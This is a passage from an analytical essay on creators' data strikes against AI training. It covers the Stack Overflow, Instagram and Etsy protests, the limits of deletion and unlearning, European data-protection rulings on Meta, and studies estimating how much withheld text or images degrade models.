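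Stack Overflow regarded the edits as damage to a shared resource. Its users had also granted a licence that they could not cancel by deleting their answers. The partnership with OpenAI went ahead, and the restored answers stayed on the site.

The Stack Overflow strike is the clearest failure among these cases. It failed at the first step of the bargaining argument because the strikers could not remove their work from the site that was supplying it for AI training. Even if they had succeeded, Stack Overflow had for years published bulk copies of its questions and answers that anyone could download. Users could still withhold future answers, and moderators could not reverse that.

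### From Instagram to Cara, 2024

Artists on Instagram had long suspected that Meta was training AI on their pictures. In May 2024 Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, confirmed this at a Bloomberg conference and credited Instagram's images for the quality of the company's image generator. Creative Bloq's *Artists threaten to leave Instagram in droves over AI art training* describes creators' anger that Meta had done this without their consent.

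Artists wanted Meta to ask permission before training AI on their work. Many joined Cara, an artist-run portfolio app that refuses AI-generated portfolios, and it grew from about 40,000 users to 650,000 in roughly a week. This is the largest number recorded in any of these protests, but it counts people joining Cara, not people leaving Instagram. According to The Mary Sue's *Why Artists Have Been Abandoning Instagram*, many artists announced the move by posting screenshots of their Cara profiles on Instagram, so they were still adding images to the platform. Business Insider's *Artists are terrified Instagram is stealing their work* (2024) called Cara an imperfect solution. Many artists found clients through Instagram and could not replace it with an app full of other artists.

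Popular Science's *Angry Instagram posts won't stop Meta AI from using your content* reported that more than 130,000 users who stayed reshared a notice saying they owned their pictures and did not consent to AI training. The notice had no effect, because they had already given Meta permission when they accepted its terms of service.

Meta did not change its policy in response to the artists' departure. In June 2024 it paused its plan to train on Europeans' public posts after a request from the Irish data protection regulator, and it resumed the plan in 2025. European users got a delay and kept their right to object, while artists elsewhere got neither. Cara was the lasting result, since it let artists show their work on a platform that no AI developer owned.

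### Etsy, November 2026

On 26 October 2026 Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, published new terms that would let the company and its partners use sellers' content to "develop, train, test and improve" AI from 16 December. Sellers had already granted Etsy a perpetual and irrevocable licence to their content, and Etsy could pass that licence on to others. Okeke (2026), in *What Etsy sellers must know about new AI training rules*, compared the old and new terms for Newsweek and found that the new clause explicitly applied the licence to AI.

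The protest had no leader and no joint demand. Some sellers wanted an opt-out, and others wanted no training at all. Many closed their shops and said why on social media. *Artists and creators are leaving Etsy in droves* (Foley, 2026) described goodbye messages "flooding" in by 18 November. Aaron Millard, a Canadian greeting-card artist, deleted an eight-year-old shop with 11,200 sales. Cognitive Surplus, which sells science-themed stationery and gifts, closed a shop with 67,000 sales over 13 years, according to *Etsy's CEO rewrote its AI rules after sellers walked out* (Sataua, 2026) in Fortune. Elizabeth Pich and Jonathan Kunz, who draw the webcomic *War and Peas* in Germany, also left.

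The Etsy shop closures spread across the UK, Europe and North America, according to Thesis9's *Can Etsy Sellers Opt Out of AI Training?* (2026), but there is no published total. Etsy reported 5.8 million active sellers for the third quarter, up 6.5 per cent from a year earlier. A thousand closures would be less than 0.02 per cent of that number.

On 16 November Etsy's vice president of customer operations, James Ossman, told sellers that they kept ownership of their work and that the company used AI to detect fraud, improve search and build tools for shops. Sellers kept leaving. The New York Times' *Many Etsy sellers close up shop over site’s new AI policy* (2026) reported that by 20 November Etsy had said it would revise the terms in response to complaints. On 23 November the chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, published new wording. Etsy now promises not to train models designed to replace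 sellers' creativity or "to create copycat versions of the items you sell on Etsy".

The promise is narrower than it may sound. Etsy and its partners can still train on sellers' content for other purposes, and sellers have no dedicated way to opt out. The promise also depends on what a model is designed to do, so a general image model might be able to imitate a seller's cards even though nobody built it for that purpose. The new terms separately forbid outsiders to train on content taken from Etsy without the company's permission, but Etsy makes that decision, not the seller. Millard told Fortune that he was not coming back.

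Still, Etsy offers better evidence than Meta that withdrawing work can change a company's behavior. The changes followed the sellers' complaints within days, and accounts of the dispute mention no court or regulator. It is less clear that the loss of training data caused the changes. Etsy's income comes from its sellers' trade, so a seller who closes her shop is also boycotting the company. In a message to sellers, Goyal stressed that "our success is tied to yours". Few of Etsy's millions of shops are known to have closed over the dispute, so the company probably had more to fear from a reputation for mistreating makers, weeks before Christmas, than from a shortage of training images.

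### Comparing the results

| Episode | People taking part | What the company changed | Future terms or past use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArtStation, 2022 | No count | Added a "NoAI" tag and banned training on tagged work | Future |
| LOFTER, 2023 | No count | Withdrew its image tool | Future |
| Xiaohongshu, 2023 | No count; four sued | No change credited to the protest | Past, through the lawsuit |
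| Fan fiction, 2023 | Dozens in the story flood; no count of locked accounts | Nothing from AI developers | Neither |
| Stack Overflow, 2024 | No count | Nothing; it restored the answers | Neither |
| Instagram to Cara, 2024 | Cara grew by about 610,000 users | Nothing for the artists who left | Neither |
| Meta, 2026 | No count | Removed "train", then paused the terms | Future |
| Etsy, 2026 | No count | Promised not to train copycat models | Future |

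Four of the eight protests came before or alongside a concession, and all four concessions concerned only the company's future conduct. None of the companies paid creators for past training or agreed to remove their work from an existing model. The illustrators who wanted a remedy for past use had to seek it in court.

The platforms conceded different amounts. LOFTER dropped the product its artists objected to. Etsy accepted a limit on the purpose of training, and ArtStation gave artists a notice that other companies could ignore. Meta postponed terms that it may still bring back.

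How much the company had to give up may explain which withdrawals succeeded better than their size does. The move to Cara was by far the largest, but it did not change how Meta treated the people who moved, while Etsy rewrote its terms after what may have been very few closures. LOFTER, Etsy and, in 2026, Meta were each introducing something new and could back down before they depended on it. Stack Overflow had already signed an agreement with OpenAI, and by 2024 Meta had already built Instagram's pictures into its image generator. ArtStation could add its tag without giving up a model of its own, so it lost little.

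If that is right, creators have their best chance after a platform announces new terms and before they take effect. Meta allowed about two weeks after the first press report, and Etsy seven weeks. But eight cases are too few to be sure, and they exclude protests too small to attract reporters, which probably failed more often.

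## Whether deleting a work keeps it out of training

None of the companies in those eight disputes agreed to remove a work from a model it had already trained. That is a problem for the bargaining argument's first premise, that withdrawing a work keeps it from the developer. A creator can delete only the copies she controls, and by the time she decides to, other people often hold several more.

### One drawing over five years

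Suppose the illustrator lives in Germany, and in 2021 she posted her heron illustration on her portfolio site and a public Instagram account. Five years later, she deletes both posts.

| Year | What happens | Who holds copies afterwards | Can she reach them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | She posts the heron | She, her web host and Meta | Yes |
| 2022 | A crawler copies the portfolio page, and someone downloads the picture for a published dataset | Also the crawl archive, the dataset's host and anyone who downloads from either | She can write to the archive and the host, but not to downloaders she doesn't know about |
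| 2023 | Fans repost the picture | Also the fans and the platforms they use | One at a time, by asking the fan or sending the platform a copyright complaint |
| 2024 | A developer trains a model on the dataset | Also the developer, whose model now carries some trace of the picture | Only with the developer's cooperation or a legal order |
| 2026 | She deletes both posts | Everyone who copied the heron between 2022 and 2024 | No better than before |

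When a creator deletes her pictures of herons, she removes only the copies she controls. A developer looking for heron pictures in 2027 could still find hers in an existing dataset or on a fan's page, and may never learn that she deleted the originals. Meta may also have trained on the originals already, since it began using public posts by adults in the EU for training on 27 May 2025.

### Archives and published datasets

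Common Crawl accepts removal requests but does not change its old files. Its executive director, Rich Skrenta, explained why in *Setting the Record Straight* in November 2025, after an article in The Atlantic accused the organisation of lying to publishers. Skrenta (2025) says the archive's file format is immutable, so staff cannot edit a published file "without breaking" its integrity. Instead, they leave the addresses in removal requests out of later crawls and hide them from the public search tools.

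That makes it hard for creators to check what has happened to their work. If the illustrator looks up her portfolio and the search tool returns "no captures", that result reflects how Common Crawl builds its index, as Skrenta pointed out, and the portfolio may still be in storage.

Even the New York Times had trouble getting its articles removed from Common Crawl. It asked for their removal in July 2023, and in its lawsuit against OpenAI it counted at least 16 million unique records of them. That November a Times spokesman said the paper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. The Atlantic later found many of the articles still in the archive, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. The spokesman then said he understood that "the majority" had been removed and that work on the rest continued. Skrenta denied having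 misled anyone and said Common Crawl had never described removal as instantaneous or complete. In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance was still urging Common Crawl to honour removal requests, this time for a group of 20 publishers including CNN and NBC, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026).

A request to the archive also doesn't reach people who already use its data. In September, Common Crawl (2025) published a list of every legal opt-out it had received, saying that many of those users didn't know about the opt-outs. It has since marked the post obsolete. Old crawls remain useful for years, as Olmo 3's use of releases from 2013 showed.

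Deletion works better against a dataset that contains only links. LAION-5B, a 2022 collection that developers have used to train image generators, pairs billions of image addresses with captions and includes no image files. If an illustrator takes a picture off her site, developers who download the collection later won't get it from that address, but those who already have it keep it. When a dataset contains the files themselves, she has to rely on the host to block access, as fan writers did when Hugging Face disabled access to stories scraped from Archive of Our Own. That didn't remove the copies people had already downloaded.

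### Licences that outlast the post

When a user deletes a post, copies remain for a time in the platform's backups. Instagram's terms allow up to 90 days for erasure. They also provide that Meta's licence "will end when your content is deleted from our systems", unless another user has shared the work through Instagram's own features and hasn't deleted it. In that case, the licence continues for as long as that copy exists.

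Pinterest reserves the right to keep removed pictures "for a reasonable period of time for backup, archival, or audit purposes", without specifying the period, and lets other users keep what they have saved. The licences users grant to Reddit and Etsy are "perpetual" and "irrevocable". Closing a Reddit account therefore does not withdraw the company's permission to use what the person wrote there, or to pass it to others.

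A licence takes away the creator's contractual objection if a platform keeps the work, restores it or supplies it to a developer, though it doesn't oblige the platform to keep anything. Stack Overflow had such a licence when it restored answers that users had tried to remove in 2024.

Open licences reach further because they give permission to everyone. A creator who releases a drawing under a Creative Commons licence, a standard form that lets anyone reuse a work on stated conditions, grants permission that is "irrevocable" under the licence's terms. She can stop offering the drawing, but anyone who received it under the licence may keep using it if they meet the conditions, such as crediting her. A developer who trained on the drawing without crediting her might be in breach, depending on whether training requires permission at all, which courts disagree about.

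### Erasure and objection in Europe

Data protection law can override some of these arrangements. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has kept in its own version, gives people a right to erasure and a right to object. A person can demand erasure when, for example, an organisation had no lawful basis for processing her data. She can object when an organisation relies on its "legitimate interests" instead of her consent, and it must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

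Both rights cover personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person, rather than works as such. The illustrator's picture of a heron probably qualifies when it is posted on an account under her name, but it may not in a dataset without her name, signature or page address.

The right to erasure is strongest when the processing was unlawful. OLG München (2025), the higher regional court in Munich, confirmed this in a December judgment about third-party tools on websites, and added that the person concerned had no right to anonymisation. Whether a creator can use the right to erasure against AI training depends largely on whether the training is lawful, and in Germany Meta has so far been more successful than its opponents in arguing that its training is.

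The main test came on 23 May 2025, when the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a request from a consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia for an injunction to stop Meta from training on public posts. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court accepted that developing an AI assistant was a legitimate interest and that alternatives such as synthetic data would not serve it equally well. It also gave weight to Meta's safeguards. The company said it removed direct identifiers such as names and telephone numbers, used only posts that anyone could already see, and let users object beforehand.

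The court found that users could reasonably expect AI training only for posts made from 26 June 2024, the date Meta had first given for the start of training. The illustrator posted the heron in 2021 and, by that standard, could not have expected it to be used for training. The court still allowed Meta to use such older posts because people had about six weeks to object or make their posts private. It conceded that going private would seriously restrict people who need to be seen, but said they could object instead.

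According to the Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), users can object to the training by filling in a form for each account, or one form for linked accounts, and need not give reasons. Meta confirms the objection by email or in the app. The form was still available in October 2026, when Cole's *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (2026) described users in both places receiving approval.

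An objection to Meta's AI training covers only the objector's own accounts, so Meta can still train on an illustrator's picture if a fan in Germany has reposted it publicly and hasn't objected. The illustrator can ask the fan to object or to delete the post. The Cologne court also noted that accounts belonging to institutions, including companies and fan pages, cannot object, so an artist can't use an objection to protect work she shows through a company page.

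Advisers have disagreed about what a late objection protects. The Hamburg authority treats it as effective for all future training. *Missed the meta AI deadline?*, a notice from the German university RPTU, reports a stricter reading by the consumer organisation that sued Meta, which is that an objection after 26 May 2025 protects only what the user posts from then on. What Meta told the judges in Cologne fits the Hamburg reading better. The company said it would leave data out of later training runs if users wanted it removed, so that the information would gradually fade from its models.

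The ruling is weaker as a precedent than it may look. It came from summary proceedings, where judges decide what is probable without a full trial. Paulina Jo Pesch, a law professor at Erlangen-Nuremberg, criticised the court for relying on informal statements by a Meta manager and on a one-page press release that the Irish data protection regulator had issued the night before the hearing. She also reports, citing two people who were present, that the judges had leaned the other way during the hearing (Pesch 2025, *AI hot mess*).

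No one has yet overturned the result. Hamburg's regulator said at the hearing that he would start an urgent procedure against Meta, but dropped it on 27 May in favour of a consistent European position. A Dutch foundation applied to the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein a month after training had begun, and on 12 August the court dismissed the application because the matter was no longer urgent. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta for the whole EU, asked the company for a report on its safeguards by October 2025, according to the commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI*. In March 2026 the commission decided one of the complaints filed by the Austrian privacy group noyb, which records the case as lost. By November noyb's list of collective actions still showed an injunction against Meta's AI training as "planned".

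Outside Europe, the illustrator would have even less recourse. Cole, whose account is American, saw the objection options only after making her connection appear to come from London, and the form then rejected her.

Artists mistook Meta's earlier form, introduced in 2023, for a way to opt out of training. WIRED found that it covered only information Meta had obtained from third parties, such as pages scraped from the web. It did not cover pictures posted on Instagram. Even for third-party data, Meta's standard reply asked people to show that their personal information had appeared in its AI's responses, which few artists could do. PetaPixel's *Artists and Photographers Bemoan There is No Way to Opt Out* (2023) reports that Mihaela Voicu, a Romanian photographer and digital artist, tried the form twice and called the process "a bad joke".

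### Orders to delete a model

Deleting a work from a company's files doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Hamburg's data protection authority told users in May 2025 that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into the model and that its influence could not be removed with the technology available at the time. An authority can, however, order a company to delete the whole model.

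In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had turned on facial recognition without asking most of its users, and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts despite promising to delete them. Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' pictures and videos.

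Vincent and colleagues warned that a company allowed to keep its models has in effect laundered the data. They cite the order as a sign that regulators can make deletion effective.

An illustrator would struggle to get the same result against a large AI developer. The FTC's case rested on deception, and a platform whose terms openly permit training has not deceived anyone in that way. The penalty would also be far heavier. Everalbum lost software built from its own users' photos, but an image generator may have been trained on billions of pictures, and a regulator would have to order the whole model destroyed to resolve one artist's complaint. The order would not affect any copies of the model that the public had already downloaded.

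Creators have another legal route if the model itself contains a copy of their work. Hamburg's regulator argued in 2024 that language models don't hold personal data, so the right to erasure wouldn't apply to them, but he gave up that view at the Cologne hearing, according to Pesch's sources. Copyright law may provide this route sooner. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich decided a case that the music collecting society GEMA had brought against OpenAI over song lyrics (LG München I, 2025). It held that lyrics a model has memorised can count as copies within its parameters, and that the German exception for text and data mining covers assembling a dataset but not the training. The case went to appeal.

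The ruling favours works that a model can reproduce closely. A model usually can't do this with a drawing that appeared only once in an enormous dataset. It is more likely to memorise a work that appears many times, so the fans who spread the heron drawing, and made it harder to delete, may also have improved the illustrator's chance of showing that a model contains it.

### Machine unlearning

Instead of leaving a model alone or destroying it, engineers can try machine unlearning, which means making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Retraining the model without the data is sure to work, but it costs far too much to do for each request. A cheaper design splits the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so a deletion request requires retraining only one of them. Developers of large generative models normally train one model on all the data,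 so they can't use this method.

Most research therefore adjusts the finished model. One common method reverses ordinary training on the author's text, making those words less probable. It also continues ordinary training on other text so that the model keeps its general ability.

In *MUSE*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight of these methods by trying to make language models with seven billion parameters forget either the Harry Potter books or a collection of news articles. Most methods reduced the models' ability to recite the text or answer questions about it. With all but one, however, an outsider could still tell from the model's responses that it had been trained on the text. The methods also often made the models worse at unrelated tasks, and they worked poorly for large removals and for requests that arrived one after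 another, as requests from artists would.

Some of the forgetting was also easy to undo. Developers often round a model's numbers to make it cheaper to run. In *Does Your LLM Truly Unlearn?*, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues rounded models that had unlearned by methods designed to preserve general ability. Before rounding, the models retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After rounding to four bits per number, they retained 83 per cent. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Shengyuan Hu and colleagues gave an unlearned model a little extra training on general encyclopaedia-style information about Harry Potter, and it began to reproduce memorised passages again. The methods seem to have suppressed the text without removing it.

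Famous novels are hard to make a model unlearn because they, and discussions of them, appear many times in the training data. A single picture of a heron leaves much less to remove, but its illustrator would have almost no way to check that the unlearning had worked. She would need a second model trained on everything except her picture, and only the developer could make one. If she asked for her whole style to be removed, the model would still have learned from artists who draw like her. She therefore has to trust the developer's promise to unlearn her work.

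### What deletion does achieve

Deleting a work mainly affects future collection. A crawler that returns to the portfolio site in 2027 won't find the heron. The Cologne case about Meta concerned public posts in active accounts, so if the illustrator deletes a picture before Meta's next training run, that run should not include it from her own account, although it might still include a fan's repost. If a developer keeps its promise not to reuse a deleted work, the heron's influence lasts only as long as the models already trained on it, and the large companies replace their models often.

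Deleting a work can keep it out of later models only if the developer collects fresh data for each one. If a company reuses a dataset it stored in 2022, and that dataset includes an illustrator's picture of a heron, each new model will train on the picture even if the illustrator has since deleted it.

New work is much easier to protect. If an artist posted a sketch in 2021 and finishes a large painting from it in 2026, there are no old copies of the painting online for her to remove. She can show it to clients privately or put it behind a login, as many fan writers did with their stories in 2023. Text changes more in revision than pictures do, so a novelist who deletes an early draft and sells the revised book only in print keeps the better version off the web unless someone scans it.

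Some strikers can keep their work out of training far more effectively than others. A newspaper that blocks crawlers from its articles today withholds reporting that no archive contains, assuming that the crawlers' operators respect its instructions and nobody republishes the articles. Programmers who stop answering questions about a newly released language withhold explanations that may not exist anywhere else. An illustrator who has posted bird pictures for 15 years can withhold only new ones, because developers already have the rest. Her position improves with each new picture she keeps back, but a single public repost is enough to make that picture available to crawlers.

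## How much a model loses when work is withheld

Strikers have bargaining power only if withholding their work harms the developer, who may not notice when an illustrator keeps a new painting off the web. Outsiders can't measure that harm in a real strike because they would need two versions of the same model, one trained with the strikers' work and one without. The closest evidence comes from a simulated strike by film viewers and from experiments in which researchers left particular kinds of text or pictures out of the training data and checked what got worse.

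### A simulated strike by film viewers

Vincent and colleagues ran their 2019 simulations on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The smaller dataset held a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people, and the larger held 20 million ratings. In each run, they removed all the ratings from a random group of users and trained a standard recommender system on the rest. They tested 16 strike sizes, from 0.01 to 99 per cent of users, and repeated each with 40 or 250 different random groups, depending on the dataset.

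Vincent and his co-authors scored the system by its successful recommendations, or hits. If a viewer had given at least four stars to six of the films held back for testing, the system had to choose the six test films it predicted she would like best, and each one she had given four stars or more counted as a hit. With everybody's ratings, the smaller system found 77.4 per cent of the possible hits. Ranking the films by average rating, which gives every viewer the same list, found about 1.4 percentage points fewer, and that difference is the benefit of personalisation. It looks small because MovieLens users rate most films highly, so even a random list contains many hits. The researchers point out that personalisation accounted for about $1 billion in revenue at Netflix.

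In the simulation, strikers kept using the site but saw a list based on average ratings. Boycotters left, so the system scored no hits for them. On the smaller system, a strike by 30 per cent of users lowered hits from 77.4 to 76.7 per cent, which removed 50.2 per cent of the benefit of personalisation. A strike by 37.5 per cent reduced the system's performance to that of a method from 1999. A boycott by 30 per cent cut hits to 53.9 per cent. On the larger system, which had 20 times as many ratings, a 30 per cent strike removed 37.0 per cent of the benefit.

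The larger system lost less because its other users hardly needed the strikers' ratings. With 30 per cent of users on strike, non-strikers lost 25.4 per cent of the benefit of personalisation on the smaller system and only 4.2 per cent on the larger one. For non-strikers on the larger system to lose 25.4 per cent, 77 per cent of its users would have had to strike. The strikers lost all of the benefit. If everyone benefited equally from personalisation, the strikers' losses would make up about 30 of the 37 points lost on the larger system.

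An artist who deletes pictures that a generator has already learned from does not cause that part of the damage. The comparable figure for the larger film system is the 4.2 per cent, which took about 41,400 strikers out of 138,000 users. Large image generators have learned from billions of pictures, so a strike by artists would probably have even more difficulty reducing their performance.

### Diminishing returns

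The more data a model has, the less it gains from each addition, because new examples increasingly repeat what it has already learned. Some error remains however much data a developer collects. The rest, which more data could remove, often falls roughly as a power of the number of examples, N:

avoidable error = c × N⁻ᵇ

Here c is a constant, and b sets how quickly the error falls. If a strike withholds a random share f of the examples, the developer has (1 − f) × N left. Dividing the new error by the old one removes both c and N:

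new error ÷ old error = (1 − f)⁻ᵇ

The exponent b differs between models and tasks. In the table, 0.1 illustrates a flat curve and 0.3 a steeper one.

| Share withheld at random | Rise in avoidable error, b = 0.1 | Rise in avoidable error, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 4% | 11% |
| 90% | 26% | 100% |

On the flat curve, strikers would have to withhold 99.9 per cent of the data to double the avoidable error. An illustrator who removed all 500 of her pictures from a collection of five billion would raise the error by about a millionth of one per cent. In their 2021 framework, Vincent and colleagues suggest that organisers use learning curves like these to decide how many people to recruit.

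The formula assumes that the developer uses all the data it has. A company with more text than it has time to train on can replace the missing part from its surplus and lose nothing. But a company with a fixed stock of text and plenty of computing power may need every page. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* examined the second situation by training models repeatedly on the same small pools of web text. With the smallest pool, models above roughly 330 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) eventually did better on the whole pool than on any of five subsets selected by quality filters, so even the text that the filters rejected was useful.

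That result helps strikers only if text is scarce, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) made it scarce by using pools of at most 10 billion tokens, drawn from a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion. A developer with access to that archive has 24,000 times as much text as the largest pool, though much of it is duplicated or useless.

### Rare subjects

If a random tenth of all artists strike, every subject loses a little work but stays well covered, so this is the weakest kind of strike for its size. Strikers can do more damage to a subject if they make most of the work on it. The film simulations show a faint version of this effect. When half the horror fans struck, the percentage fall in hits was 7.16 times as large for the remaining horror fans as for other non-strikers. The ratio was 9.02 for users under 18 and 1.11 for men, a large group with ordinary tastes.

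These ratios compare very small losses. Hits fell by 0.24 per cent for the remaining horror fans and 0.27 per cent for the remaining under-18s, against 0.03 per cent for everyone else. When half the users who gave their occupation as artist went on strike, recommendations for the other artists improved slightly. The researchers expected groups with unusual tastes to have the strongest effect on their own members. Only one of their two statistical tests supported this, so a few extreme groups may account for the pattern.

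The arithmetic is more encouraging for strikers when the model is an image generator. Suppose the generator has learned from a billion pictures, of which 1,000 show one region's embroidery, and ten artists made 600 of those. Their work makes up less than a millionth of the dataset but 60 per cent of its pictures of that embroidery. If the formula applies to the embroidery separately, with b at 0.1, their strike raises the avoidable error on that subject by about 10 per cent. The true loss could be smaller, because the model also learns from other embroidery, or larger, because learning curves can be steeper for very small collections.

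Vincent argues in his newsletter, Data Leverage, that such bottlenecks are becoming more common. As companies sell general-purpose models into more fields, they encounter more subjects with only about ten real experts. Withholding those experts' knowledge could matter even though their share of all training data is negligible.

Books offer some evidence of what a model loses when work is withheld. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tested language models on 12,916 books, some of which were in Books3, a pirated collection that developers had used for training. The models had to supply a name missing from a passage. Jia and Nagaraj used a pattern in the publication years of Books3 titles to separate the effect of the collection from other differences between the books. Models did better on books in the collection, and the advantage was greatest for less popular titles, probably because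 other websites quote and discuss famous novels at length, so a model can learn their characters' names without the books.

*Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, a reply on the legal scholar Matthew Sag's website, rejects the headline result, a gain of roughly 21 to 23 per cent for some models. It calls the gain an artefact of the method and of a very narrow definition of performance. The second criticism is hard to answer if the question is how good a model is overall, since few users want one that can fill in names. It matters less for the claim about rare works, because a model probably will know less about an obscure novel that is missing from its training data.

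Rare work is hard to replace, but often few people want anything like it. Withholding it then gains an author little, because a developer can tolerate being bad at a subject its customers ignore. Strikes are most promising in subjects that few people can supply text on and many will pay for, such as specialist medicine or a national language. Fan fiction writers have a harder time, since even those who supply nearly all the text in a tiny genre may find that companies are willing to do without it.

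### Test data

Scarcity affects test data differently. Developers use this data to check whether a model has improved, and the random error in a test score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. The formula for strikes therefore applies with b equal to 0.5. Withholding 30 per cent of the questions makes the score about 20 per cent noisier, and withholding 90 per cent makes it just over three times as noisy. If a model gets half of 400 questions right, its score has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. With only 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points, enough to hide many real improvements.

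Specialist tests of AI models often contain hundreds of questions rather than billions of examples, so a few experts could withhold a large share of one. Most illustrators and novelists have no such data, because a portfolio isn't a test unless someone adds questions or judgements to it. The people best placed to withhold test data are those whom AI companies pay to write questions or rate answers, but even they have little power if the company can easily hire others who know the subject equally well.

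### How much of the web is already closed

Website owners have been withholding text on a large scale since 2023 by blocking AI crawlers. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three widely used collections of training text, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They counted a token as restricted if its source site completely barred at least one of a set of crawlers run by AI developers and web archives. The restricted share of tokens in the three collections rose from about 1 per cent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 per cent by April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent within a year. News sites had the highest share, at nearly 45 per cent.

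The terms of service on these sites restricted much more of the text. Between 45 and 55 per cent of tokens came from sites whose terms limited crawling or the use of their content, but Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers ignore such terms. If developers obeyed them, and the missing text were a random 45 per cent, avoidable error would rise by about 6 per cent, based on the flat curve. News sites and forums are not a random selection, so the loss on current events or practical advice might be greater.

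More recent counts measure websites instead of tokens. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) covers 3.4 million working sites in five countries, crawled in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70 per cent in Germany to 3.82 per cent in the Czech Republic. These figures count a small shop's site the same as a national newspaper's, and popular sites opt out much more often, so the opted-out share of text is probably higher.

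The same survey found that companies that host or build websites had set 78 per cent of the opt-outs in the Czech Republic by default, mostly through one online-shop platform, Shoptet. When a company only offered an opt-out that owners had to turn on, at most 2.1 per cent of its sites used it. Strike organisers could therefore withhold more text by persuading one platform to change its default than by persuading thousands of site owners one by one. However, Shoptet's default protects text from online shops, and a developer may not miss product descriptions very much.

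The blocks also fall unevenly on AI companies. Among the largest sources in C4, Longpre and colleagues found that sites barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9 per cent of tokens, Anthropic's from 13.3 per cent and Meta's from 4.1 per cent. An uneven block can hurt a company more than the size of the loss suggests, because its rivals still have the text. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) describes news outlets that sold a licence to one AI company and blocked the other popular AI crawlers.

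### What obeying the blocks costs

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, ran the most direct test of what developers lose by respecting blocks on AI crawlers. They took FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, and removed every page from sites that had such blocks in January 2025, including pages copied before the block. This cut the collection by 8 per cent. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter language models, one on the full collection and one on the reduced version.

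On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 per cent and the one trained without the blocked text averaged 42.8, a difference too small to matter. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, roughly another 4 per cent of the text, the average was 42.6. The model without news did no worse on questions about changing facts or political claims. Fan and colleagues attribute this to other sites republishing what newspapers report. Even after they removed the New York Times, many documents that shared long passages with its articles remained.

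The model that respected the blocks was worse with facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements written to mislead it. The clearest sign of a loss was in medicine. In a longer run, after the model had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, the researchers continued training with pages from blocked medical sites mixed in. It then scored 63.0 per cent on questions from biomedical research, against 61.4 per cent without those pages. Adding blocked news pages, or blocked mathematics and science pages, brought no clear gain.

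These results understate how much a strike could hurt a model if text were scarce. Both models that Fan and colleagues compared on general knowledge were trained on 100 billion tokens, drawn from collections many times that size. Obeying the blocks changed the kind of text available but not the amount used in training, because other pages replaced the missing ones. The models were also tiny by current standards, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap grows with size. They did establish that most blocked text had close enough substitutes on the open web in January 2025.

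Removing copyrighted work lowered performance more in Norwegian, which has far less text available. At the government's request, the National Library of Norway and two universities tested what copyrighted books and newspapers contribute to a language model. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes models with seven billion parameters trained on either 40 billion words without this material or 82 billion words with it. Across 28 tasks, the model trained with the copyrighted work scored 6.73 per cent higher on average.

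Most of the benefit of copyrighted text seems to have come from newspapers. The model trained without copyrighted text scored 6.37 per cent higher after further training on newspapers alone, although they made up only nine billion words. Some of that gain may have come from the extra training itself. Further training on nonfiction books raised the score by 3.22 per cent, while further training on fiction lowered it by 1.40 per cent.

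That last figure is limited evidence of fiction's value to a model, because the tasks included translation, summaries and factual questions, and none tested whether a model could write a good story. The model trained on fiction produced more varied text, and de la Rosa and colleagues call for tests designed to measure what fiction contributes. A newspaper publisher could use these results to show a measurable loss, but a novelist would have almost nothing to bargain with.

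The advantage of the copyrighted text shrank when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model probably trained mostly on English. Further training on written instructions also reduced it. A developer that already has a strong English model may therefore need Norwegian newspapers less than one starting from scratch. This is discouraging for writers in small languages, who might otherwise seem to have unusual bargaining power.

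The Norwegian project also had a small withdrawal, after some rights-holders saw the results and asked for a new interpretation of the agreements that had let the team use their newspapers. The team couldn't release its models as planned, so it removed about a billion words, a fortieth of the smaller collection, and trained replacements that performed about as well. On the flat curve, a loss of that size raises avoidable error by roughly 0.25 per cent. The rights-holders delayed the release and changed the training data through their agreements, without visibly harming the models' performance.

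Two smaller experiments found modest losses. *Stacked from One* (2026) reports that a language model predicted text less well after continued training without Books3 than with it. The paper suggests that professionally written books are well structured and contain less noise than other data. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes adapting a small model to draw conclusions from the evidence in articles. Using only the 1,431 of the 2,657 articles that had permissive licences lowered the model's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

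### Models trained only on permitted work

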